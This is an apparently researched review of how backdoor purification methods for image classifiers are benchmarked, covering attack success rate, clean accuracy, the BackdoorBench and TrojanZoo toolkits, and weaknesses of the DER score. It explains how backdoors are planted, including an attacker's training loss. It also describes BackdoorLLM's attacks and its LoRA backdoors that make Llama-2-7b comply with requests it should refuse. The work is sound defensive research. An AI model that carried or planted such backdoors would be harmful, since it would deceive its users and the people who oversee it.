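# Benchmarking Backdoor Purification: Attack Success, Clean Accuracy and Transfer to Large Pretrained Models

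## Backdoors, purification and the two basic measurements

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but produces an output the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger can be as simple as a single pixel or a small black-and-white checkerboard, and the chosen output is usually one fixed label, called the target class. Backdoor purification means changing a trained model to remove this behaviour while preserving its ordinary performance. Some papers call this repair, mitigation or removal.

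*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, dates the first attacks to 2017 and the first countermeasures to 2018, and reviews 183 defenses from the years up to 2025. Researchers usually compare purification methods by planting backdoors in their own models, running each method on them, and measuring how well the backdoor and the model still work.

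Suppose a team downloads a checkpoint, the saved weights of a trained image classifier, from a public repository. The team wants to fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own photographs for their own task. Nobody on the team knows who trained the model or on what data, and another user's warning has made them suspicious. They have a few thousand images whose labels they trust, far too few to train a comparable model from scratch, so they want to purify the checkpoint before fine-tuning it.

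*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) assumes a defender in nearly this position. The attacker can alter part of the training data, interfere with the training process, or both. The defender has the trained weights and a small trusted dataset, called the clean set, but does not know the trigger or the target class. The size and origin of the clean set matter a good deal. The defender in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) also has no knowledge of the original training data.

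Under this threat model, the team cannot check whether purification worked, because testing for the backdoor requires putting the trigger on some images, and only the attacker has the trigger. The team can confirm that the classifier still handles ordinary photographs. For evidence that purification removes backdoors, it depends on experiments in which the experimenters planted the backdoor themselves and could therefore test for it.

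### How the backdoor gets in

In the most common attack, data poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training examples but does not change the training procedure. If the attacker alters M of the N training examples, the poisoning rate is M/N. CIFAR-10, the collection of small images on which researchers test most defenses, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a poisoning rate of 10% means 5,000 altered images and 0.5% means 250.

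A dirty-label attack also changes the labels. The attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a horse, labels it "airplane", and does the same with enough other images that the model learns to associate the trigger with "airplane". Anyone who looks through the data can notice the wrong labels, so some attackers prefer a clean-label attack, in which they add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leave every label correct.

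Clean-label attacks poison only images from the target class, which limits their poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 10%, as Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) note for one such attack in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. CIFAR-100 spreads the same number of images over 100 classes, so poisoning an entire class gives a rate of only 1%, as Abad and colleagues note. A 1% rate on CIFAR-100 is therefore low for a dirty-label attack but the maximum for a clean-label one.

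Most experiments use all-to-one attacks, which send every triggered input to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the image's true class.

### Purification among the other defenses

Several kinds of defense do not change the model, so their results should not be compared with those of purification. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defenses, group defenses by the stage at which they are applied. Before training, a defender can screen the dataset for poisoned examples, but only with access to the dataset. After training, a defender can test whether a model contains a backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, stress that a model found to have one still needs purifying. While the model is in use, a defender can reject inputs that seem to carry a trigger. This leaves the weights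 unchanged, so anyone who copies the checkpoint without the filter also gets the backdoor.

Purification produces new weights that the team can fine-tune or share without an extra safeguard. It is also the only one of these options that can permanently damage the model's ordinary abilities.

### How the main methods work

The simplest method is plain fine-tuning (FT), which continues ordinary training on the defender's clean set and can change every weight. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Because FT computes this loss only on clean images, a model that still reacts to the trigger can have as low a loss as a model with no backdoor, as long as it classifies clean images equally well.

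Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models with four different backdoors. For each model, they followed a straight line through weight space from the backdoored weights (t = 0) through the fine-tuned weights (t = 1) to t = 2. Between 0 and 1 the clean loss fell, but the trigger kept working for three of the four attacks. A little beyond t = 1 the trigger began to fail, while clean performance hardly suffered. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough. Their theoretical explanation, which is less rigorous than the experiment, assumes that the backdoored weights sit at a minimum of the loss on triggered images, so that this loss grows roughly in proportion to t² as the weights move away. That holds where the loss surface curves upwards, but a minimum can also have flat directions, along which the backdoor would survive a large change in the weights.

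D3 (Distance-Driven Detoxification) maximises the distance from the original weights while keeping the clean loss below a small threshold. In the main experiments, D3 measures this distance only in the network's linear layers, to limit overfitting to the small clean set. It also holds the overall size of those weights fixed, because scaling them up would add distance without changing any prediction.

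Feature Shift Tuning (FST), from Min and colleagues, works on a similar principle. It replaces the final classification layer's weights with random ones, then trains the whole network on the clean set. The loss includes a penalty, α⟨w, w_ori⟩, that grows as the new classifier weights w align with the old weights w_ori. Without the old classifier, the layers below have to change the features they compute, which tends to break the link between trigger and target class.

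Pruning methods delete parts of the network. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes Fine-Pruning (FP) as removing the neurons that respond only weakly to clean inputs, because some of them may serve the trigger, and then fine-tuning the rest of the network.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) chooses which neurons to prune by testing how the network responds to changes in their weights and biases. Wu and Wang scaled each neuron's weights and biases up or down within a fixed budget, choosing the changes that most harmed performance on clean images. Backdoored networks broke down more easily than a clean one, and most of their errors were predictions of the target class, even though no image contained a trigger. ANP therefore learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for every neuron so that the network does well on clean images with and without these changes.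 It then deletes the neurons with low values and does no fine-tuning afterwards. Because there are few mask values (4,810 for ResNet-18, a common small image network with 11 million weights), 500 clean images can be enough to fit them.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the suspect model. The defender fine-tunes one copy on the clean set and freezes it as the "teacher". The other copy, the "student", then trains on the same images with an added loss that penalizes differences between the two networks' attention maps, which record where in the image a layer responds most strongly. Li and colleagues found that the student kept considerably less of the backdoor than a model that was only fine-tuned, even though the teacher is itself just a fine-tuned backdoored model.

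Adversarial unlearning searches for a substitute for the trigger, which the defender does not have. I-BAU, the usual example, finds an input perturbation that makes the model misclassify clean images, adjusts the weights so that the perturbation stops working, and repeats. The I stands for "implicit" because each weight adjustment accounts for the resulting change in the worst perturbation. How well the method works depends on how closely the perturbations it finds resemble the real trigger.

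### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly.

Suppose a ten-class model has a backdoor whose target class is "airplane". It is tested on 1,000 clean images and on another 1,000 images that do not show airplanes and have the trigger added. Before purification, the model labels 930 of the clean images correctly and 980 of the triggered images "airplane", so clean accuracy is 93% and ASR is 98%. After purification, it labels 915 clean images correctly and 30 triggered images "airplane". Clean accuracy has dropped by 1.5 percentage points, to 91.5%, and ASR by 95 points, to 3%. The model may have labelled the other 970 triggered images correctly or assigned them to other wrong classes. ASR does not distinguish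 these cases, so a further measure, robust accuracy, is needed.

The condition that no triggered image shows an airplane is easy to overlook. If the evaluator had drawn the 1,000 triggered images evenly from all ten classes, 100 of them would be airplanes, and a perfectly purified model would correctly label those 100 "airplane". Its ASR would then be 10% instead of 0%. The same error adds 1 percentage point with 100 classes and 0.1 points with 1,000, so a perfect purification would seem to work better on datasets with more classes. The error can also determine whether a method passes, because Song and colleagues accept a purified model only if its ASR is at most 10%.

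Wu and Wang state that they remove target-class images before computing ASR in the all-to-one setting. Many definitions leave this unspecified, so readers have to infer the practice. The definition in *BackdoorBench* does not mention an exclusion, but Wu and colleagues state that ASR and robust accuracy can never add up to more than 1. This is guaranteed only if target-class images are excluded, because when the target class is "airplane", a triggered airplane classified correctly would count towards both. Even with the exclusion, an ASR slightly above zero does not prove that a backdoor survived, because a model that never had one also sometimes misclassifies a bird as an airplane.

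It is easy to score well on either measurement alone. A model that answers "frog" to everything has an ASR of 0% and, on ten balanced classes, a clean accuracy of 10%. An untouched model keeps all of its clean accuracy and all of its backdoor. Similar failures occur in real experiments. When Abad and colleagues ran a range of defenses on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, all but one either left ASR high or pushed clean accuracy towards zero. Wei and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger and train it away, and it left one of their models with exactly the figures it started with, 93.47% clean accuracy and 99.92% ASR, presumably because it found no trigger to work on.

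Between these extremes, a defender can often lower ASR by giving up some clean accuracy. Wu and Wang fine-tuned a model with a Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a faint pattern mixed into the whole image. At a learning rate of 0.01, ASR fell from 100% to 47.17% and clean accuracy from 94.82% to 92.12%. Doubling the learning rate lowered ASR to 10.20% and clean accuracy to 88.98%. An author who reported only ASR could therefore make plain fine-tuning look about as strong as they wanted by raising the learning rate.

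Even so, Abad and colleagues found that ASR was reported for about 65% of the defenses at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, while clean accuracy was reported for 48% and 39%. Their survey includes detection methods, which may not produce a changed model whose accuracy can be measured, so the gap is probably smaller among purification papers.

Wei and colleagues report both measurements on CIFAR-10. All models are PreAct-ResNet18 networks, a variant of ResNet-18, trained with a poisoning rate of 10%, and the clean set has 2,500 images. The BadNets attack uses a small visible patch as its trigger.

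| Method | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: ASR | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.32% | 95.03% | 93.47% | 99.92% |
| FT | 89.96% | 1.48% | 92.78% | 96.11% |
| FP | 91.31% | 57.13% | 93.17% | 99.26% |
| ANP | 90.88% | 4.88% | 92.97% | 84.88% |
| NAD | 89.87% | 2.14% | 92.17% | 97.69% |
| I-BAU | 89.15% | 1.21% | 87.00% | 50.53% |
| D3 | 90.77% | 0.74% | 92.29% | 0.22% |

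The clean-accuracy columns barely indicate whether purification removed the backdoor. On the Blended model, FT and D3 differ by half a point in clean accuracy but by about 96 points in ASR. The team with the suspicious checkpoint can measure only clean accuracy, so it could not tell these two outcomes apart.

D3's inventors reported the results that show it clearly ahead, and the older methods did far better when their own inventors tested them. Against a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10, Wu and Wang measured an ASR of 0.46% after ANP, compared with 84.88% in the table, and Li and colleagues measured 4.04% after NAD, compared with 97.69%. The experiments differ in network architecture and attack details. Wu and Wang used a smaller clean set, which should have made it harder to remove the backdoor with ANP. Li and colleagues set the strength of NAD's extra loss separately for each attack, which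 a defender who does not know the attack cannot do.

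## The benchmark toolkits and what a run consists of

Researchers build benchmark toolkits to avoid discrepancies like these. A toolkit collects many attacks and defenses in one codebase, so a researcher can plant a backdoor once and run every purification method on the same model with the same clean set. BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo both cover image classifiers in depth. BackdoorBench has the larger collection of methods, while TrojanZoo's experiments are closer to the case of a downloaded checkpoint.

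### One run of BackdoorBench

The repository page that Wu and colleagues maintain gives the commands for runs such as testing how well NAD removes a BadNets backdoor from a CIFAR-10 classifier. A short script first draws the trigger, which in their example is a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of a 32-by-32 image. Other attacks need more preparation, and some use a pretrained network to generate the altered images. Because this preparation takes a long time, the project offers ready-made triggers and images for download.

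The attack script then plants the backdoor. For a data-poisoning attack, the evaluator sets a poisoning rate, and the toolkit poisons that share of the training images and trains a network on the resulting dataset. Attacks such as WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, assume that the attacker also controls training. For these, the toolkit uses the attacker's training procedure, which can learn the trigger and the weights together.

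Either way, the script saves a result file containing the backdoored model and the poisoned data. The evaluator passes the name of the folder that holds this file to a defense script, such as the one for NAD, which loads the model, takes a clean subset and returns a purified model. For the fine-tuning methods, Wu and colleagues set this subset to 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The toolkit then tests the purified model on clean and triggered test images and reports clean accuracy, ASR, robust accuracy and two combined scores, one of which is DER.

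Every attack and defense comes with a settings file, and the script uses its values unless the evaluator overrides them. In the 2022 release, the defaults made class 0 the target ("airplane" on CIFAR-10) and trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images. Wu and colleagues deliberately keep training basic, without the refinements practitioners use to raise accuracy. This reduces accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, where a clean PreAct-ResNet18 reaches 93.65%. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64 images in 200 classes, the same architecture reaches only 57.81%, so purification there starts from a model that misclassifies more than two in five images.

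The evaluator still has to choose the dataset, the architecture, the attack, the strength of its trigger, the poisoning rate and the defense. The defense's settings also deserve a deliberate choice, although the defaults make it easy to skip. When Wu and colleagues varied one setting per defense on CIFAR-10, I-BAU's results hardly changed, while the pruning methods' ASR and clean accuracy both changed a great deal. NAD lost much of its clean accuracy when its attention loss had a high weight, and with a low weight it could not lower ASR against Blended. A default run therefore tests each defense with only one set of settings, and the defaults may suit some defenses much better than others.

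An evaluator who only wants to test a new purification method can skip the attack, because the project publishes its backdoored models with their poisoned training and test sets, sorted by dataset, architecture, attack and poisoning rate. Teams that use the same files also start from the same backdoor. If each team planted its own "BadNets at 1%", the backdoors might differ in strength. Wu and colleagues note that attack performance often fluctuates widely between repetitions, because each repetition poisons a different random selection of images.

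### What the BackdoorBench numbers count

BackdoorBench has grown considerably since 2022, but its set of published results has grown less than its list of methods.

| Version | Attacks implemented | Defenses implemented | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper, 2022 | 8 | 9 | 8,000 |
| Preprint, January 2024 | 16 | 27 | 11,492 |
| Preprint, July 2024 | 20 | 32 | 11,492 |
| Journal article, August 2025 | 20 | 32 | 11,492 |
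| Repository page, November 2025 | 16 | 28 | not stated |

Each evaluation is one combination of attack, defense, poisoning rate, dataset and architecture. In the January 2024 preprint, Wu and colleagues ran 12 of their attacks against 16 of their defenses. They used five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%) and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The four architectures were PreAct-ResNet18, the older and newer convolutional networks VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. By July they had added four attacks and five defenses to the code, and the journal version raised the number of analysis tools from 18 to 23, but the number of evaluations stayed the same throughout. When a paper cites BackdoorBench for "32 defenses", the number refers to defenses implemented in the code, about half of which are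 not in the main comparison.

The comparison is also missing roughly a quarter of the 15,360 cells in a full grid of 12 attacks, 16 defenses, five rates, four datasets and four architectures. Part of the reason is probably technical. The pruning methods ANP, EP and BNP use information from batch-normalization layers, which ConvNeXt and vision transformers normally lack. If those three methods could not run on those two architectures, that would account for 1,440 of the 3,868 missing cells. Leaderboard averages are comparable only between methods that have results in the same cells, since a method that never ran on the hard architectures will have an inflated average.

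Wu and colleagues also choose methods to implement partly by how easy they are to reproduce. They leave out methods that have too many settings or whose results vary too much between runs with the same settings. This is sensible for a shared codebase, but it means that a method's absence is weak evidence about its strength. FST and D3, both described above, are not among the implemented defenses, so an evaluator who wants to include them in the comparison has to add them.

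In November 2025, the repository page listed fewer methods than the papers do. The three missing defenses (FREAK, AEVA and SCALE-UP) are all detectors, so their absence does not affect a comparison of purification. The four missing attacks matter more, because two of them, Adap-Blend and BELT, come from papers written to show how attacks can get past existing defenses. The page lists eight architectures, twice as many as the published evaluations use. The repository's licence forbids commercial use, which matters to a company that wants to screen its own models.

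### TrojanZoo and the downloaded checkpoint

The defender in BackdoorBench purifies a model with clean images from the dataset it was trained on, then keeps using it for the same classes. The team in the earlier example instead wants to fine-tune the checkpoint for its own task, which usually means keeping most of the network and replacing the last part.

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is built around this situation. It divides a network f into a feature extractor g, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier h, which turns those numbers into a label. The attacker publishes a malicious g. The victim attaches a new h, by default a single layer, and trains either h alone (partial tuning) or both g and h (full tuning).

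To make the malicious extractor, the attacker minimises the average over the training images of

ℓ(f(x ⊕ r), t) + λ ℓ(f(x), y),

where x ⊕ r is the image x with trigger r added, t is the target class, y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss. The first term teaches the network to obey the trigger and the second keeps it accurate on clean images, with λ setting the balance. The attacker may not know which classifier the victim will attach. One solution is to train with a stand-in classifier. Another, which an attack called Latent Backdoor uses, is to ignore the classifier and push the features g(x ⊕ r) of triggered images towards the average features of the target class.

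The attack strongly affects how much of the backdoor survives the victim's own training. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, partial tuning changed ASR by at most about two points. Full tuning lowered it from 72.4% to 30.4% for BadNets and from 91.5% to 27.1% for TrojanNN, an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. After full tuning, ASR was still 95.3% for Latent Backdoor and 88.7% for IMC, which optimises the trigger and the model jointly.

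These figures come from victims who fine-tuned on the same dataset the attacker used. When Pang and colleagues moved extractors from ImageNet images to CIFAR-10, the order of the attacks reversed. BadNets reached an ASR of 77.0%, while Latent Backdoor fell to 10.0% and IMC to 14.3%, close to chance with ten classes. They suggest that the stronger attacks fit their trigger too closely to the original data. For the team with the checkpoint, the most dangerous attack on a benchmark may not be the most dangerous for its own photographs, so the experiment should take into account how much the two datasets differ. BackdoorBench's standard run has no step that could reveal this effect.

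By February 2022 TrojanZoo had 8 attacks, 14 defenses, 6 metrics for attacks and 10 for defenses. The attack metrics include ASR, the model's confidence in its wrong answers and the area under a curve of ASR against lost accuracy. Only about half of the defense metrics apply to a purified model. These are mainly the fall in ASR, the fall in clean accuracy, the corresponding confidence scores and the running time. The others measure how well a detector finds triggered inputs, suspicious models or the trigger itself. For each attack and setting, Pang and colleagues made 10 backdoored models, tested each on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, and averaged the results.

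Some of the toolkit's conventions can mislead readers. Pang and colleagues use "clean accuracy drop" to mean the difference in clean accuracy between a benign and a backdoored model when they assess an attack, and the difference before and after purification when they assess a defense. Their "ImageNet" has only ten classes, so results on it are weak evidence about the 1,000-class dataset. A higher value of the transparency setting α makes the trigger more visible in their formula, but α = 0 means a fully opaque trigger in their experiments, so the setting needs checking before reuse.

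### Which of the listed defenses purify a model

Only two of TrojanZoo's 14 defenses, Fine-Pruning and adversarial retraining, change the suspect model. Adversarial retraining trains the network to produce the same output under slight input perturbations, on the assumption that a trigger works like such a perturbation. Of the other twelve, three alter incoming images to weaken a possible trigger, four look for triggered inputs, and five inspect the model for signs of a backdoor. TrojanZoo uses Neural Cleanse for this last purpose, while BackdoorBench also uses the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructs to repair the model.

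BackdoorBench has a larger share of purification methods, but Wu and colleagues classify defenses by stage, and the stage alone does not identify them. They place 18 of the 32 after training. Activation Clustering (AC) and Spectral Signatures (SS) are among these 18, even though both filter poisoned examples out of the training set, which the team with the checkpoint has never seen. D-BR and EP do change a trained model, but they also take the poisoned training set as input. AEVA only gives a verdict on whether the model has a backdoor. Sorting the methods by what the defender has to possess gives a more useful division:

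| What the defender needs | What the defense produces | BackdoorBench methods |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect model, usually with a small clean set | A changed model | FT, FP, NAD, NC, ANP, I-BAU, CLP, BNP, MCR, FT-SAM, NPD, SAU, RNP |
| The poisoned training set | Filtered data, or a model trained or repaired with its help | AC, SS, ABL, DBD, D-ST, D-BR, EP, SCAn, Beatrix, SPECTRE, AGPD, STRIP (on training data) |
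| The suspect model while it is in use | A decision or correction for each input | NAB, FREAK, STRIP (on inputs), TeCo, SentiNet, SCALE-UP |
| The suspect model | A verdict on the model | AEVA |

Thirteen methods thus fit the team's position, and all were on the repository page in November 2025. Unlike the others, CLP needs no clean images, since it chooses which neurons to prune from the weights alone.

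Published comparisons often put the first two rows of this table side by side. Wu and colleagues discuss 15 defenses when they compare poisoning rates, and seven of these need the poisoned training set. The toolkit makes such comparisons easy because every defense script reads a result file that contains both the backdoored model and the attacker's data. The project's website advertises fair comparison "under unified settings", but while the attack, dataset and architecture are the same for each defense, the defender's access to the poisoned data is not. If AC scores better than NAD, this shows that a defender with the poisoned data can do better than one without it. That is useful to a company that collected its own data, but it gives the team no reason to prefer AC, which the team cannot run.

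The repository's demonstration command runs ABL, a defense that trains a new model while trying to isolate and unlearn the poisoned examples. An evaluator who copies that command to test purification will instead be testing a defender who still has the training data.

Ranking purification methods together with input filters causes a different problem, because the two can fail on opposite attacks. In the experiments of Pang and colleagues, Fine-Pruning lowered the ASR of BadNets by 82.9 points but that of IMC by only 26.9. STRIP, which blends each input with clean images and flags it if the prediction stays unusually stable, caught 7% of BadNets inputs and 99% of IMC inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. The order in a joint ranking would depend on the attack, and the ranking would have to compare a fall in ASR with a detection rate, which measure different things. An operator who controls the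 deployed system could sensibly use both methods.

The same method can assume defenders with access to different data. BackdoorBench uses AC to filter training data, while Pang and colleagues run it on inputs at the time of use, since a person who downloads a checkpoint has no poisoned dataset to clean. BackdoorBench lists STRIP twice, once for each purpose. When reading a comparison, checking what each defense received as input is safer than relying on its name or stage.

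### Toolkits for other questions and other kinds of data

TrojAI was designed to test whether a given model contains a backdoor. Pang and colleagues described it in 2022 as a closed contest with more than 10,000 image and text models, in which participants did not know the attacks. This secrecy prevents developers from tuning a defense to the listed attacks, as they can with BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo. However, it also prevents outsiders from learning which kind of attack caused a failure, and it rules out adaptive attacks designed against a particular defense. The main score was accuracy at detecting backdoored models. The team could use a high-scoring method to decide whether a model needs purification, but the score is not evidence that any purification method works.

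For text, Wu and colleagues point to OpenBackdoor, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues published in 2022 as a common framework for textual backdoor attacks and defenses. BackdoorMBTI is designed to handle several kinds of data. Yu and colleagues (2024), who built it, argue that earlier benchmarks mostly stay within one domain while real attacks have spread to text and audio. They consider TrojanZoo hard to extend to new kinds of data, whereas Pang and colleagues present it as extensible to language. Yu and colleagues also say BackdoorBench supports text, but its published evaluations use only image datasets, and Wu and colleagues list language processing as future work. A text classifier therefore needs one of the other toolkits for now.

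Models that generate text or images need other measurements, because the attacker has no fixed list of labels to pick a target from. *BackdoorLLM* covers generative language models, and SourcePulse's summary of it lists four families of attack: poisoning the training data, editing the weights directly, steering the model's internal activations, and corrupting the model's step-by-step reasoning. The project's introductory page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, offers five ready-made backdoors that make Llama-2-7b comply with requests it should refuse. They come as LoRA weights, small sets of additional parameters that a user loads on top of the original model. An evaluator can therefore start from an existing backdoor here too, although Llama-2-7b dates from 2023 and is far smaller than current leading models. *BackdoorDM* is a similar benchmark for diffusion models, which generate images, and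 includes nine attacks and four defenses.

### Choosing a toolkit for a given checkpoint

Because the team does not have the attacker's trigger, it can only use a toolkit to test purification methods on substitute models. The team plants known backdoors in models that resemble the suspect one, finds out which method removes them with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy, and then applies that method to the suspect model. The best toolkit is the one whose test conditions most closely match the real case.

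BackdoorBench is the natural choice if the team wants to keep the checkpoint's classes and the architecture is one of the eight it lists. The team should compare only the thirteen methods in the first row of the table above, and replace the default clean subset with images like those the team has. Applying the best-performing method to the suspect model will take some extra work, because the defense scripts require a result file from one of the toolkit's own attacks, including the poisoned data.

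If the team plans to attach a new classifier and fine-tune, as in the original example, the experiment should follow TrojanZoo's design, with a malicious extractor, a new classifier, and a second dataset for the team's task. TrojanZoo alone is not enough, though. On CIFAR-10, its Fine-Pruning barely reduced clean accuracy but left most of the Latent Backdoor and IMC attacks in place. Its adversarial retraining lowered the ASR of every attack by more than 80 points but also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points. It would be better to run BackdoorBench's purification methods within TrojanZoo's sequence of steps. The team would then measure ASR after purification and again after fine-tuning, because full tuning alone removed much of the BadNets and TrojanNN backdoors and could otherwise make a weak purification method look effective.

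Neither toolkit is well suited to image-text encoders such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions. Wu and colleagues name CLIP as a planned extension, but the repository page still listed only image classifiers in November 2025. A team with such a checkpoint has to assemble its own attacks, purification methods and tests, and can reuse little from BackdoorBench beyond the order of the steps.

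## Scoring a purified model

Besides ASR and clean accuracy, BackdoorBench reports robust accuracy and two combined scores, DER and RIR, which each weigh a security gain against the loss of clean accuracy. A combined score makes methods easy to rank, but it can give a badly damaged model the same score as a sound one.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. With N triggered test images, none of them from the target class,

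robust accuracy = (images assigned to their true class) / N

With target-class images excluded, no image counts towards both robust accuracy and ASR, so the two add up to at most 1. If the sum is below 1, the difference is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to a wrong class other than the attacker's target.

In the earlier airplane example, the purified model has an ASR of 3%. If it labels 900 of the 1,000 triggered images correctly, robust accuracy is 90% and the gap is 7 points. If it labels 500 correctly, robust accuracy is 50% and the gap is 47 points. In the second case, anyone who knows the trigger can still make the model fail about half the time, which is enough for an attacker who does not care which wrong label it gives.

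Wu and colleagues interpret the gap as a measure of how well a defense restores correct predictions. Across their four datasets, it grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and they conclude that recovery is harder when there are more classes. However, ordinary errors explain much of this pattern. A PreAct-ResNet18 trained without any backdoor misclassifies about 42% of Tiny ImageNet, 29% of CIFAR-100, 6% of CIFAR-10 and 2% of GTSRB, so even a perfect purification would leave a large gap on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The only part of the order these errors don't explain is that GTSRB has a larger gap than CIFAR-10 despite its higher clean accuracy.

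For comparison, the evaluator trains a model without a backdoor on clean data and tests it on the same triggered images. Its robust accuracy is a realistic ceiling for the purified model, and may be lower than its clean accuracy because a trigger such as Blended's covers the whole image and can obscure its content.

The same model gives a floor for ASR, which *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports for attacks that make a model misclassify one class as one other class. A model trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as "deer" but 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat". An ASR of 6% after purification would therefore suggest a surviving backdoor in the truck experiment, but in the dog experiment it would be ordinary confusion between similar animals.

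*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports robust accuracy as poisoned sample accuracy (PA), and *SemPurify* (2026) uses the same abbreviation. Both methods clean the incoming image and leave the model unchanged, so their PA measures that model's accuracy on cleaned images.

### The defense effectiveness rate

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced DER together with a purification method called FT-SAM. At each training step, FT-SAM shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the clean loss, then updates the model to lower the loss at that shifted point. BackdoorBench adopted their score:

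DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔC-Acc) + 1] / 2

Here ΔASR is ASR before purification minus ASR after it, and ΔC-Acc is the same difference for clean accuracy. A score of 1 means ASR fell from 100% to 0% with no loss of clean accuracy. A score of 0 means clean accuracy fell from 100% to 0% while ASR did not fall. Leaving the model untouched gives 0.5. The max functions count any rise in ASR or clean accuracy as zero change, which Zhu and colleagues justify by saying such rises are rare.

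The following figures are invented. All four outcomes start from a ten-class model with an ASR of 98% and a clean accuracy of 92%.

| Outcome | ASR after | Clean accuracy after | Calculation | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 98% | 92% | (0 − 0 + 1) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Purifier A | 3% | 80% | (0.95 − 0.12 + 1) / 2 | 0.915 |
| Purifier B | 15% | 91.5% | (0.83 − 0.005 + 1) / 2 | 0.9125 |
| Collapsed model | 0% | 10% | (0.98 − 0.82 + 1) / 2 | 0.58 |

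Purifier A scores slightly higher than purifier B, although A lost 12 points of clean accuracy and B lost half a point. As long as neither ASR nor clean accuracy rises, the formula for this starting model simplifies to 0.53 plus half the difference between clean accuracy and ASR, so it weights the two equally. Few users would do the same. A photo-sorting service would probably prefer B, since nearly all its inputs are ordinary pictures, while the operator of a door lock might accept A's errors because B would let an intruder through on one attempt in seven.

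The collapsed model predicts "frog" for every input and still scores better than no purification. The problem is worse when the starting model has low clean accuracy, because collapse then lowers accuracy by less. On Tiny ImageNet, the backdoored models of Zhu and colleagues had an average clean accuracy of 56.35% and an average ASR of 89.64%. Replacing each of them with a model that always predicts the same non-target class would give an average DER of about 0.67. I-BAU, an actual purification method, averaged 0.63 on those models.

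In the results of Zhu and colleagues, who introduced DER, some defenses score fairly high despite a large loss of clean accuracy. Against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, ANP reduced ASR to zero but also cut clean accuracy from 57.81% to 30.34%, and its DER was 0.845. Neural Cleanse lost almost 35 points of clean accuracy against BadNets on CIFAR-10 and scored 0.79. Zhu and colleagues also write that I-BAU's loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows up as a low DER, but its average of 0.935 is the second highest of the nine methods they compare.

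The max functions cause a different error because they give no credit for a gain in clean accuracy. In one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of only 84.55%, probably because a 10% clean-label attack puts the trigger on every training image of the target class, so the model never sees an ordinary example of it. FT-SAM raised clean accuracy to 90.72% and left an ASR of 3.52%. ANP lowered clean accuracy to 82.55% and left an ASR of 0.18%. ANP received the higher DER, 0.989 against 0.982, although its model misclassified about eight more clean images in every hundred.

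A score of exactly 0.5 is also ambiguous. Neural Cleanse scored 0.5 against one attack because it returned the model unchanged. It scored 0.5 against Input-Aware, whose trigger differs from image to image, because a slight rise in ASR counted as zero. ANP scored 0.5 against SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern, because ASR and clean accuracy both fell by roughly 0.6 points. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared defenses on BackdoorBench models and reported a score of 0.500 for Neural Cleanse on five of seven CIFAR-10 attacks. One cannot tell from the score alone whether the method failed to find a trigger or tried to remove one and failed.

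### Weak attacks and missing starting values

The highest possible DER depends on the strength of the attack. If a backdoor works on only 40% of triggered images, a method can reduce ASR by at most 40 points, so DER cannot exceed (0.40 + 1) / 2 = 0.70. In the Tiny ImageNet results of Zhu and colleagues, the all-to-all version of BadNets started with an ASR of 27.81%, which limits DER to 0.64. FT-SAM reduced that ASR to 2.09% while losing 3.75 points of clean accuracy and scored 0.61, the best result of any method on that attack. Its average DER is 0.922 over all eight attacks and would be 0.966 without the all-to-all attack.

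Within one table, every method faces the same DER ceiling, (1 + starting ASR) / 2, so the harm is moderate. Comparisons between averages are less safe because one paper may include more weak attacks than another. Comparisons across poisoning rates have the same problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, the strongest existing defense had an average DER of 0.83 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 0.59 at 0.1%. The paper attributes low scores at low rates to the difficulty of detecting the backdoor, but part of the drop could come from attacks that were weaker to begin with. Only the starting ASR values can separate the two explanations. An evaluator can avoid the confusion by printing the ceiling next to each DER.

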